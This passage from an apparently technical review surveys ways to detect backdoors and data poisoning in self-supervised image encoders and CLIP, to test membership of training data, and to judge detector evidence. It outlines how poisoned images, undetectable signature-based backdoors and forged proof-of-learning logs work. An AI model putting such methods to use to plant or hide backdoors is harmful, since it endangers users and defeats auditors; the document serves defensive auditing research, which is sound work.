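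One possible reason is that the attacker in SSL-Backdoor adds the trigger to genuine pictures of the target class, so a poisoned picture of a bird probably has an embedding near those of other birds. The clean-label attack on CLIP works similarly, and it was also the hardest for Huang and colleagues to detect.

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, introduced a search for this kind of poison. Their method, PatchSearch, looks for a small part of an image that behaves like a trigger:

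1. It trains an encoder on the suspect images and sorts their embeddings into 1,000 clusters.
2. It takes two images from each cluster and finds the square in each image that did most to put it there.
3. It pastes each square onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the cluster that the square came from. This is the poison score.
4. It drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores and repeats steps 2 and 3 on the rest until none are left.
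5. It trains a classifier to recognise the 20 highest-scoring squares, then uses the classifier to search the whole dataset.

Steps 2 to 4 score only about 8,000 of the 127,000 images in ImageNet-100. In tests with 0.5% to 1% of the images poisoned, at least 96% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. The final classifier found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images, and about half of the images it removed were poisoned. On one encoder, the attack's success rate fell from 42% to 0.7% after retraining.

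PatchSearch gives an auditor unusually direct evidence of poisoning. If the same strange square appears in most of the top 20 images, the auditor can paste it onto new images and test whether it triggers the backdoor. The number of images removed is less informative, because PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images from a clean dataset but only 1,100 to 2,400 from the poisoned ones.

The method assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the picture, and it needs a model that has learned the backdoor well. Tejankar and colleagues couldn't detect the attack with one combination of encoder and training method, so they cleaned the data using a more vulnerable encoder.

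When Chen, Gui and colleagues re-tested PatchSearch with the same kind of extra classifier they added to DEFUSE, it found 98% of the SSL-Backdoor poisoned samples but only 27% of the CLIP backdoor ones, nearly the opposite of local outlier detection's strengths. An auditor could reasonably use PatchSearch on image-only collections and local outlier detection on captioned ones, or run both if resources allow.

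### Training a model to separate the poison

ASSET, the method of Pan and colleagues, can also find triggers that aren't patches, but it needs a small set of images known to be clean. They used 1,000. The program trains a detector in two alternating steps. The first step uses the clean images and reduces a loss, and the second uses the suspect images and increases the same loss. With f₁ to f_c as the detector's c outputs for an image x and f̄ as their average, the loss is

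$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big(f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2$$

This is the variance of the outputs, so it doesn't require labels. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean images, because both sets contain them. Only the suspect set contains poison, so poisoned images end up with a high loss.

If poison is rare, the second step mostly increases the loss on clean images. ASSET therefore uses a second, smaller network to pick out the most suspicious images in each batch and increases the loss only on those. To set the final threshold, it assumes that at least half the data is clean, fits a bell curve to the half with the lowest losses, and removes the images that fall far outside it.

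On CIFAR-10, ASSET found an average of 95% of the poisoned images from three attacks and removed 0.54% of the clean images. One of the attacks was CTRL, which uses a faint trigger that DECREE had missed. ASSET found 97% of CTRL's poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 81% to 2.5%.

Pan and colleagues support the approach with a theorem about the best possible detector. If P is the distribution of clean images and Q that of poisoned ones, its lowest possible error is

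$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \lVert P - Q\rVert_{TV}\big)$$

The term on the right is the total variation distance, which equals 1 when the two distributions never overlap. In that case a perfect detector exists, but the theorem doesn't show how to find it. The distributions can overlap if the trigger occurs naturally, as the birthday cake does.

The 1,000 clean images came from the same dataset as the suspect ones. To audit a web crawl, an auditor would need clean images that represent everything in it, because a kind of picture missing from the clean set could be mistaken for poison. Pan and colleagues left CLIP out of their study because its training also uses text.

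### Checking whether images match their captions

An auditor can also search for captions that don't match their images, because many attacks on CLIP pair an image with a false description. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces SafeCLIP, which looks for these mismatches before the model has learned them. SafeCLIP first trains the image and text encoders separately for five passes through the data, which groups similar images together and similar captions together. One more pass at a very low learning rate then loosely connects the two encoders. After this, a picture of a cat with a caption about a plane should have a low similarity score, because the picture is grouped with other cat pictures and the caption with other captions about planes.

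Yang and colleagues found that this score could no longer distinguish poisoned pairs from clean ones after one pass of ordinary CLIP training. Local outlier detection, in contrast, uses a model that has already learned the backdoor.

SafeCLIP treats an image-caption pair as safe if it very probably belongs to the group with high similarity. At first, 7% to 11% of the data passed, depending on the dataset. At most 0.0025% of these safe pairs were poisoned, compared with 0.05% of the full dataset. SafeCLIP then trains on the safe pairs as usual and on the remaining images and captions separately, adding another 1% of the data to the safe set after each pass.

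SafeCLIP is more a training defence than a detector. It initially holds back roughly 90% of pairs, so being held back is little evidence that a pair is poisoned. When Huang and colleagues used its similarity score for detection on ResNet-50, the AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.86. It was lowest on the photo filter and the clean-label attack. The clean-label attack uses true captions, so there is no mismatch to find.

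An auditor can also use a public CLIP model to look for mismatched pairs, without training anything. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) included this test as a baseline. The test found 97% of the pairs poisoned with a patch while removing 4.6% of the clean ones, but it found only 1% of the poison in the attack that uses concepts such as a clock as triggers. LAION used a similar filter, and repeating it after downloading the images could catch crude cases in which somebody has since replaced a picture.

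TraceGuard, the researchers' own method, compares each pair with the rest of the collection. It uses public encoders to find the ten images most similar to image i, then measures how well their captions agree with its own:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in NN(i)} \cos(t_i, t_j)$$

Here t_i is the embedding of image i's caption. A picture of a dog captioned "banana" gets a low score because similar pictures have captions about dogs. TraceGuard also makes the reverse comparison, from captions to images, and looks for phrases that recur suspiciously often. It prioritises removing examples that rank near the top on several measures and uses the pattern in the rankings to set how many to remove.

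Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison, including 99.6% of the poison that used concepts as triggers. It also removed an average of 5.4% of the clean data. But although it found 91% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, which plants triggers in captions, that attack still worked 94% of the time after retraining.

TraceGuard also works poorly when poison is rare. For the BadCLIP++ attack, it missed the poison at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%. On clean data, it removed 5% to 10% of the samples in single-source collections and 20% of those in a mixed collection, so an auditor can't treat a large number of removals as a sign of an attack.

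Li and colleagues also report that a baseline called Detect-CLIP, apparently the method of Huang and colleagues, found only 4.8% of the patch poison. This may be because Li and colleagues' setting requires filtering before any model has trained on the suspect data. An encoder that hasn't learned the trigger wouldn't be expected to separate images containing it from other images.

### From millions of pairs to billions

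Huang and colleagues appear to have run the largest published trials of these methods, on Conceptual 12M and RedCaps, which each have about 12 million pairs. SLOF had an AUC above 0.93 on both datasets for every attack except the clean-label one, where its AUC was about 0.90 on Conceptual 12M and 0.89 on RedCaps. Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on 127,000 images, and Li and colleagues timed TraceGuard's main calculations on up to about 600,000 examples.

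LAION-5B has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, about 2,500 times as many as Huang and colleagues searched in Conceptual Captions. If computing time grows in proportion, scoring them all would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on 100 GPUs. Training a CLIP model on them first would take about 250,000 GPU-hours. An auditor who already has a CLIP model trained on the collection could try using that model instead.

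Training on a small sample would take less compute, but the search might then fail. A 1% sample of a collection with 300 poisoned images would contain about three of them, and a model trained on so few probably wouldn't learn the backdoor that the search is meant to detect.

Reviewing the results is a bigger obstacle. Flagging 1% of LAION-5B would give the auditor 58.5 million images to inspect. At one second per image, this would take 16,250 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. If the collection contained 1,000 poisoned images and all of them were flagged, only one in every 58,500 flagged images would be poisoned, and many of the poisoned images would look like ordinary photographs.

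Creators of large collections rely on automatic filters for the same reason. *MONET* used three classifiers to screen for sexual or otherwise unsafe content and removed any image that at least one flagged. After this and other safety checks, 118.6 million images remained. People then inspected only the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of known unsafe images. Auditors looking for poison have no such classifiers and usually no known examples to start from.

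An auditor can still avoid reviewing every flagged image separately. A backdoor needs many samples with something in common, so the auditor could group the flagged images by caption and appearance and start with the largest groups. The birthday cake stood out because the same picture and caption kept recurring. For each suspicious group, the auditor could run trigger inversion with the shared caption as the target, or paste a recurring patch onto unrelated images. This would miss an attacker who varied the captions and used a trigger too faint to see, and it can't find poison in images that have disappeared from the web.

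## Testing whether an encoder was trained on particular data

Suppose an auditor finds 300 poisoned images in a public collection and wants to know whether a particular encoder was trained on them. Even if the model card names the collection, the developer may have filtered out the poisoned images, used only part of the collection, or downloaded it before an attacker swapped them in. The developer's download records could answer the question, but only if they exist and the developer will share them.

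An auditor who knows the trigger should try it on the encoder first. If it works, the encoder is unsafe regardless of where the backdoor came from. Tracing the source can still help establish who was responsible and which other encoders need checking. Tracing also matters for targeted poisoning, which has no trigger to try.

Membership inference tests whether a particular sample was in a model's training data. It needs only the trained model and the sample, and it relies on models responding differently to data they were trained on.

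### EncoderMI

*EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first membership test for contrastive encoders. Contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of altered copies of each training image, so those embeddings should be more similar to each other than the embeddings of altered copies of an image the encoder has never seen.

The auditor makes n altered copies of image x, for example by random cropping, and computes their average similarity under the suspect encoder f:

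$$m(x) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(f(x^i),\,f(x^j)\big)$$

The default is ten copies, which gives 45 pairs. To set the average similarity above which an image counts as training data, the auditor trains a stand-in, called a shadow encoder, on half of another set of images and holds back the other half. The auditor then picks the threshold that best separates the two halves and applies it to the suspect encoder. A more accurate version sorts the 45 similarities and feeds them to a small neural network.

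The neural network was right 86% to 91% of the time for CIFAR10 encoders and 89% to 97% of the time for Tiny-ImageNet encoders, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy depended on how much the auditor knew about the suspect encoder's data, architecture and training method. In the best CIFAR10 case, the network identified 93.5% of the training images but, judging by its published precision, also flagged about 10% of the unseen ones.

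These encoders were unusually easy to test. Each was trained on only 10,000 images for 1,600 passes, while a web-scale encoder is trained on hundreds of millions of images for far fewer passes. In the researchers' experiments, the test became less accurate as the training set grew. Developers can weaken the test by stopping training early, although this made classifiers built on the encoder less accurate.

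Liu, Jia and colleagues also tried EncoderMI on CLIP. OpenAI keeps CLIP's training images secret, so they collected 1,000 pictures from Google image search, using words such as "clock" and "bus", and treated them as probable training images. To make images that CLIP couldn't have seen, they joined another 2,000 search results in pairs. They repeated this with pictures from Flickr. EncoderMI was right 66% to 75% of the time, and the published figures imply that it flagged 29% to 56% of the joined pictures as training images.

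This is very weak evidence that CLIP memorized its training images. One random crop of a joined picture may show a clock and another may show a bus, so the crops' embeddings would differ in any encoder. The test might have produced similar results on an encoder trained on none of the pictures.

Poisoned images can cause the opposite problem, a false positive. A backdoored encoder gives nearly the same embedding to every image with the trigger, so altered copies of a triggered image will have similar embeddings as long as the trigger survives the cropping. EncoderMI could therefore flag a triggered image as training data because of the backdoor, even if the encoder was never trained on it.

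### Newer tests on CLIP-style encoders

*Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models* (Ko, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenCLIP encoders whose training data is public. Its simplest test measures the similarity between an image's embedding and its caption's, which CLIP training increases for training pairs.

Their strongest test also uses pairs that the encoder can't have been trained on, such as pairs posted online after its release. It measures the mean and standard deviation of these pairs' image-caption similarity, then labels pairs from a mixed pool as probable training data if their similarity is well above that mean. Finally, it trains a classifier to tell the embeddings of the two groups apart. With the threshold set to flag 1% of pairs outside the training data, this classifier found 72% to 76% of the LAION training pairs, compared with 5% to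 8% for the simple similarity test.

Later work has tried other signals. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) reports that a single image's embedding is enough to infer membership under some contrastive training methods, although Liu, Jia and colleagues had found a similar approach no better than guessing. *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares an image's embedding with that of a corrupted copy. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) uses text alone, which could help when poisoned images have disappeared from the web and only their captions remain.

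The main doubt about these results is that the classifier may have learned to recognise LAION instead of signs that the encoder was trained on a pair, because Ko and colleagues took their training pairs from LAION and their unseen pairs from other datasets. They argue that a real investigator would face the same mixture of sources. But an investigator also needs to know whether the test would classify a LAION-like pair as training data when the encoder had never seen it.

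A test might well separate LAION's training pairs from unseen pairs without detecting training, because LAION's creators used CLIP to discard pairs whose captions fitted badly. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) measured this effect in LAION-MI, a benchmark for image generators. The training pairs had an average CLIP similarity of 0.270, while pairs from a later crawl averaged 0.241. This difference alone separated the groups with an AUC of 0.668. When the unseen pairs were chosen to have matching similarities, the AUC fell to 0.503.

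Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, demonstrated the problem with a classifier that did not use the model under test. They trained it on 300 images to distinguish old training photographs from photographs collected from Flickr a decade later, and it beat most of the real membership tests. They also gave the tests two groups of images that had both been in the training data, and one test still separated the groups with an AUC of 0.91.

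*OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is a fairer benchmark built around a LLaVA-style model with an OpenCLIP encoder. It compares 1,000 of the encoder's LAION training images with 1,000 images from COYO-700M, a dataset collected at around the same time. Ten membership tests all performed close to chance. Even the best did slightly worse than a classifier that reached an AUC of 0.554 from DINOv2 embeddings alone, without using the model being tested.

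| Test | Unseen data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, image-caption similarity | Other datasets | 0.75–0.79 |
| Ko and colleagues, trained classifier | Other datasets | 0.92–0.94 |
| Zhu and colleagues, classifier that ignores the model | Photographs from a decade later | 0.99 |
| Miyamoto and colleagues, ten tests of the encoder's training data | Similar images from the same period | 0.45–0.53 |

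Miyamoto and colleagues' tests used the language model's outputs, so a test with direct access to embeddings might do better. Evaluating it would still require a fair comparison between training data and other data, which some recent work lacks. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that again compares LAION images with Flickr images from 2025 or later. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between the two groups in most of the benchmarks it checked. LAION-MI was mostly unaffected, but checking image features alone can't show how well the captions fit the images.

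### Pooling evidence from many images

A signal too weak to identify one training image may show up across thousands. Dataset inference uses this to test a whole collection. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, developed a version to help encoder owners detect stolen copies:

1. Divide images from the owner's training set into two parts.
2. Compute the suspect encoder's embeddings for one part and fit a statistical model of where they lie.
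3. Use this model to measure how likely the embeddings of the other part are, and do the same for similar images that the owner's encoder never saw.
4. Run a t-test to check whether the training images score higher on average than the unseen ones.

With P as the second part of the training images, N as the unseen images and p as the fitted model, the test asks whether this difference is reliably above zero:

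$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\log p(f(x)) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\log p(f(x))$$

For an encoder trained on ImageNet, the p-value was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. For six encoders trained on unrelated data, the p-values ranged from 0.075 to 0.62, so the test flagged none of them at the usual threshold of 0.05. Six encoders are too few to show that the false positive rate is low.

The test also flagged encoders that were never trained on the owner's images. Dziedzic and colleagues trained a copy to imitate the ImageNet encoder's embeddings of house numbers, and the test gave a p-value of 0.0003. An owner looking for theft wants this result, but for an auditor tracing poison, it means that an encoder that tests positive could have been trained to imitate another encoder instead of being trained on the collection.

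Dataset inference is harder when the encoder was trained with heavy augmentation, such as strong random cropping and colour changes. The encoder rarely receives exactly the same picture twice, so it learns features that also work on new images. Its embeddings of training images and new images therefore have almost the same distribution. Dziedzic and colleagues used 200,000 ImageNet training images to detect the remaining difference.

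EncoderMI can benefit from the same augmentation because it tests the altered copies directly. In experiments by Liu, Jia and colleagues, EncoderMI was more accurate when more of the auditor's alterations matched those used in training.

Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, combine this idea with dataset inference. Their method takes large and small crops of each image, then measures how similar the crops are to one another and how much cropping changes the similarities between different images. It compares the results for the dataset with those for private images the suspect encoder can't have seen, and checks whether the gap is larger than for a shadow encoder trained without the dataset. The method needs only 0.1% of ImageNet's training set, or about 1,300 images. Encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of images need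 a different test, according to *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (2025).

Poison often comes in groups, but pooled tests are still hard to use on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that sets of only five to ten items are enough in some cases. However, the auditor also needs similar poisoned images that the encoder hasn't seen, and perhaps only the attacker has any. Near-identical images also provide little independent evidence. A t-test would treat the 798 birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions as 798 separate observations, when they amount to little more than one.

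### Why these tests can't support an accusation

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the problem goes beyond poor benchmarks. Anyone who accuses a developer of using certain data has to show that the test rarely accuses an innocent one. For data x, test result T and the range S that counts as positive, the false positive rate is

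$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[T(f, x) \in S\big]$$

Here D∖{x} is the developer's training set without x. The probability concerns many models trained without x, but the accuser has only one model, which may have been trained with x. The accuser usually doesn't know the rest of the training set or the exact training procedure either.

Testing the same model on other unseen data does not measure how often a test would wrongly accuse developers who did not train on x. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained without x has a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 otherwise, while its loss on all other unseen data is always 1. A test that treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of training would wrongly accuse half of all innocent developers, but it would appear to make no mistakes when checked against the other unseen data.

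They also examine ways to find better comparison data, since data collected after training differs from the training data in subject and style. An accuser could compare items published just before and just after the developer's cutoff date, but this gives little evidence about older data, and the stated date may be wrong. An author could compare a published work with unpublished drafts, but publishing a work can change what other web pages contain. For example, a model that wasn't trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to a name the author had rejected, because so many other pages mention it. A widely copied poisoned image could leave similar traces elsewhere on the web.

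*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) shows how a developer could challenge an accusation of having trained a model on particular images. Rezaei and Liu took images that a test had identified as training data and searched another dataset for similar ones that the model hadn't seen. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, a test's false positive rate rose from 0.003% on ordinary unseen images to about 5% on the similar ones. They didn't test encoders, but the problem could be serious when testing whether an encoder was trained on poisoned images, because an encoder that learned from one set of birthday cake images might react the same way to another set.

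One reply to Zhang and colleagues is to train the missing models, those without the disputed images. Researchers can do this in a laboratory, where they know the data and the training procedure. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 such models with no false positives among them. Huang and colleagues' model took about 100 GPU-hours to train on Conceptual Captions, so 300 models like it would take about 30,000 GPU-hours. Scaled up to LAION-5B, 300 models would take about 75 million GPU-hours.

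Auditors could also use the tests more selectively. Zhu and colleagues found that membership tests performed close to chance on properly matched images, but became feasible when the developer had fine-tuned the model for several passes, when the auditor had the original captions, or when the auditor pooled a set of images. These conditions strengthen the signal, but they don't provide models trained without the data. Rezaei and Liu suggest using membership tests to guide the search for further evidence. An auditor might use them to decide which developers to ask for records.

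### Random marks planted before release

A data owner who plans ahead can avoid the need for those missing models. Zhang and colleagues describe how:

1. Create n possible marks.
2. Choose one at random and add it to the data before publication. Keep the others unpublished.
3. After a developer releases a model, score how strongly it responds to each of the n marks.
4. Conclude that the model learned from the data if the published mark ranks in the top k.

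The false positive rate is then at most k/n. Suppose n is 10,000 and k is 1. For any model that didn't learn from the data, at most one of the 10,000 marks can rank first. The owner chose the published mark at random, without any influence on the model, so the chance that it happens to be that one is at most

$$\frac{k}{n} = \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.01\%$$

This holds even if the model responds oddly to some marks, and it doesn't require knowledge of the architecture, the training procedure or the rest of the data. If the owner tests 50 unrelated encoders, the chance of even one false accusation is at most 0.5%.

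The guarantee depends on the owner choosing the mark fairly and fixing the scoring method and k in advance. An owner who tried 20 scoring methods and reported the best would raise the limit to 0.2%. To convince others, the owner could publish a cryptographic hash of the full list of marks and the chosen mark before releasing the data. If other websites copy the marked images, a positive result may mean that the model learned from the copies.

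In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news site hides a random string in an article. For images, the hidden marks could be faint random patterns. To test a suspect encoder, the owner could add each pattern to 100 unrelated images and measure how similar their embeddings become. Testing 10,000 patterns would require a million embeddings, which would cost about $100 at $0.0001 each.

In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced radioactive data, a related way to mark labelled images. The owner picks a random direction in feature space for each class and changes the images slightly to shift their features that way. A classifier trained on them tends to align its weights for the class with the chosen direction. If the classifier was not trained on the images, any alignment is due to chance. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a fixed vector and a random direction has a standard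 deviation of about 1/√512, or 0.044, so a similarity of 0.2 or more would occur by chance only about three times in a million. Sablayrolles and colleagues could detect the marks even when only 1% of the training images had them.

Data isotopes, which Wenger and colleagues introduced in 2022, let people mark their own pictures, for example by blending in a faint image. The owner can later test a classifier using only queries, by adding the mark to new pictures and checking whether it raises the classifier's confidence in the associated class more than unrelated marks do.

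Both methods were designed for classifiers, and a self-supervised encoder has no class weights or class scores to examine. The mark would also have to survive heavy cropping and colour changes during training. Most owners have far fewer images than the 58.5 million that make up one percent of LAION-5B. A mark on a few hundred images may leave no detectable trace, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the encoder was not trained on them.

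### Using the attacker's trigger as a mark

A backdoor trigger works much like a data isotope, but an auditor who uses it as a mark can't apply the k/n rule, because nobody drew the trigger at random from the patterns being compared. If the auditor creates 9,999 other patterns and the encoder responds most strongly to the attacker's, the auditor still can't conclude that the test has a false positive rate of 0.01%.

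Attackers may choose a trigger because encoders respond strongly to it. Liu and Zhang's optimised pattern worked on up to 53% of images with LLaVA's clean encoder, so it would probably have outperformed thousands of random patterns even without poisoning. A natural trigger such as a birthday cake has a similar advantage over random noise.

The encoder could also have learned the trigger elsewhere. Another collection might contain the same poison, two attackers might both have used a plain white square, or somebody might have altered the encoder's weights with BadEncoder. In each case the trigger would work even if the encoder had never been trained on the images the auditor found.

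The evidence is stronger when the trigger is a complicated, random-looking pattern that appears nowhere else. Testing the trigger on several reference encoders would show whether encoders in general respond to it. If only the suspect encoder responds, that calls for an explanation from its developer, but the auditor still can't reliably estimate the chance of a false accusation. If a record proves that the attacker drew the trigger at random from a known set, the k/n rule would apply to that set.

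A working trigger may not come from an attack. Xie and colleagues note that dataset owners sometimes plant backdoors as ownership marks and later activate them to show that a model used their data. These schemes mostly target classifiers trained with labels. An auditor who finds a working trigger should ask the dataset's publisher about it, but a backdoor planted to mark ownership can still harm people who use the model.

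### Training records from the developer

A developer can provide more direct evidence by recording the training itself. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, describe a kind of log called a proof of learning. It contains the model's weights at successive points in training, called checkpoints, along with the data in each batch and settings such as the step size. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded training step and compares the result with the next checkpoint. With θ_t as the weights at step t, B_t as the batch and g as the training rule, the step passes if

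$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - g(\theta_t, B_t) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance ε allows for small differences, such as those between computers.

If the log is accurate, the auditor can search it for the poisoned images. The log could also expose an attack like BadEncoder, because weights altered after training wouldn't match the last checkpoint.

The developer needs a lot of storage and the verifier a lot of computation. An encoder with 100 million parameters takes about 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 40 terabytes. Repeating every step would take about as much computation as the original training. The verifier also needs access to the training data. Xie and colleagues describe a related scheme, proof of training data, in which the developer discloses the data, code and checkpoints. They expect developers of commercially valuable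 models to refuse in most cases.

A dishonest developer might also leave the poison out of the log. Kong and colleagues show how to do this for a single sample. Whenever the sample appears in a batch, their program draws many replacement batches without it and picks one that would change the weights in nearly the same way. The forged log then passes the verifier's check. Kong and colleagues could produce valid forgeries for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

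Checking a random 1% of the training steps might not catch a developer who forged the steps that used 300 poisoned images. If each image appeared once, in a separate batch, the verifier would have a 95% chance of checking at least one forged step. But one image has only a small effect on a batch of 2,048, so that step could still pass. The verifier starts each check from a recorded checkpoint, so it doesn't measure the combined effect of many changes that are each within the tolerance. Those changes could add up in the encoder and might create a backdoor.

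Kong and colleagues tested small classifiers and removed one sample at a time, so they haven't shown that a developer could hide a whole backdoor this way. They also found that forgery fails for outliers, samples that differ greatly from the rest of the data. That could make some poison hard to hide, since Huang and colleagues' search finds poisoned images by their unusually isolated embeddings.

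Forgery would also be harder if the developer had to publish a hash of the full list of training files and fix the batch order before training began. The developer could not then pick replacement batches later. This only works for encoders that have not yet been trained.

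## Judging how much the test results prove

A detector's published error rates give the chance that it will flag a backdoored encoder and the chance that it will flag a clean one. An auditor with a flagged encoder needs to know the chance that it is backdoored, which also depends on the base rate (the share of encoders of this kind that have backdoors).

### From error rates to a probability

Let π be the base rate, d the share of backdoored encoders that the detector catches and f its false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged encoder is backdoored:

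$$P(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In tests by Feng and colleagues, the encoder scanner DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders (99.1%) and 2 of 111 clean ones (1.8%). If it scanned 100,000 encoders at those rates, and one in 1,000 was backdoored, it would flag 99 of the 100 backdoored encoders and about 1,800 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 5% of the flagged encoders would be backdoored.

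| Base rate | Chance that a flagged encoder is backdoored | Range if the false positive rate is between 0.2% and 6.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 63% to 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 14% to 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.5% to 31% |

The last column reflects how few clean encoders were tested. With two false alarms in 111, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 6.4%. The uncertainty is greater for individual architectures. DECREE flagged none of the 24 clean CLIP encoders, but even if those 24 were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. They probably aren't independent, because they came from one downloaded encoder.

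Odds make the calculation easier. A DECREE alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 99.1/1.8, or about 55. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the odds rise from 1:999 to 55:999. A second alarm from an equally accurate, independent test would raise the probability to 75%. Two scanners that search for small triggers aren't independent, though, because an unusual clean encoder could set off false alarms in both.

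By the same arithmetic, at a base rate of one in ten, an encoder that passes DECREE has only a 0.1% chance of being backdoored, assuming that real attackers use the kinds of backdoor it was tested on. If DECREE could catch only half of the backdoors in circulation, a pass would lower the chance from 10% to about 5%.

### Cases on public model hubs

Nobody has measured what fraction of image encoders are backdoored. The best evidence from public model hubs concerns ordinary malware, which runs harmful code on the user's computer and needs no trigger in an image.

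*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes a program that monitored 12,973 model files from Hugging Face for suspicious system commands. It flagged 86 files, of which 14 (16%) were malicious, or about one in every 930 files monitored. Nine of the malicious files connected to an outside computer, while some of the others did little more than open a web browser and may have been experiments. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports a model on Hugging Face containing a reverse shell, which lets an attacker control the victim's computer remotely. Hugging Face removed the model within two days.

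These cases show that attackers upload harmful models, but we can't use one in 930 as the base rate for learned backdoors. Planting a backdoor takes different skills, and the attacker benefits only if a victim later processes an image containing the trigger.

The largest search for learned backdoors was part of TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, write that researchers ran the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. They conclude that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". This is a reason to assume a low base rate of backdoors, although the detectors may have missed some.

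An auditor should therefore give the probability for several base rates and explain which seems most suitable. One in 1,000 may be too high for an encoder whose hash matches a well-known official release. A higher figure could be reasonable for an altered copy from an anonymous account.

### Why laboratory error rates may not carry over

Researchers usually make their own backdoored models, using attacks they already know about, and they may leave out weak backdoors, as in DECREE's test.

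TrojAI provided a harder test because NIST withheld the test models. Teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on those models and returned the scores. Over the programme, NIST and its partners made 19,264 models for training and testing, about half of them backdoored. The table gives the AUC of trigger-inversion detectors in the image classification rounds.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
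|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

DECREE, which some of the same Purdue researchers helped build with TrojAI funding, had an AUC of 0.998 in its designers' own test. The TrojAI models were classifiers rather than self-supervised encoders, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, skilled, experienced teams scored noticeably lower on withheld models than most detector papers report.

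Detectors that work on one set of models can do poorly on another. NIST tested the detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors became more general with each round. An auditor's encoder may differ from a benchmark's encoders more than the models in those rounds differed from each other.

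Reese and colleagues also tested the detectors on language models with less reliable backdoors, which NIST had left out of the official tests. On question-answering models, the detectors' AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. Results were much worse on a set of 12 larger language models, where at least one of the four detectors with perfect scores on the official test fell to roughly chance. A detection rate measured on strong attacks may therefore be nearly right or badly wrong for weak ones, and nobody has run this comparison on image encoders at a similar scale.

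False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. These models tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately misleading inputs. This suggests the detectors were partly reacting to the same feature, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. Different methods can still add information, since combinations of detectors from several teams outperformed combinations from a single team.

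### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors won't remove all of this uncertainty. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that no program can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time.

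Their first theorem applies to any classifier that the auditor can only query. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature made with a secret key, then triggers the backdoor by making tiny changes to an input so that it carries a valid signature. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored and original models disagree. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The theorem covers classifiers built on CLIP, so querying such a classifier can't prove that it has no backdoor. The theorem doesn't cover an auditor who has the weights and might notice the signature check.

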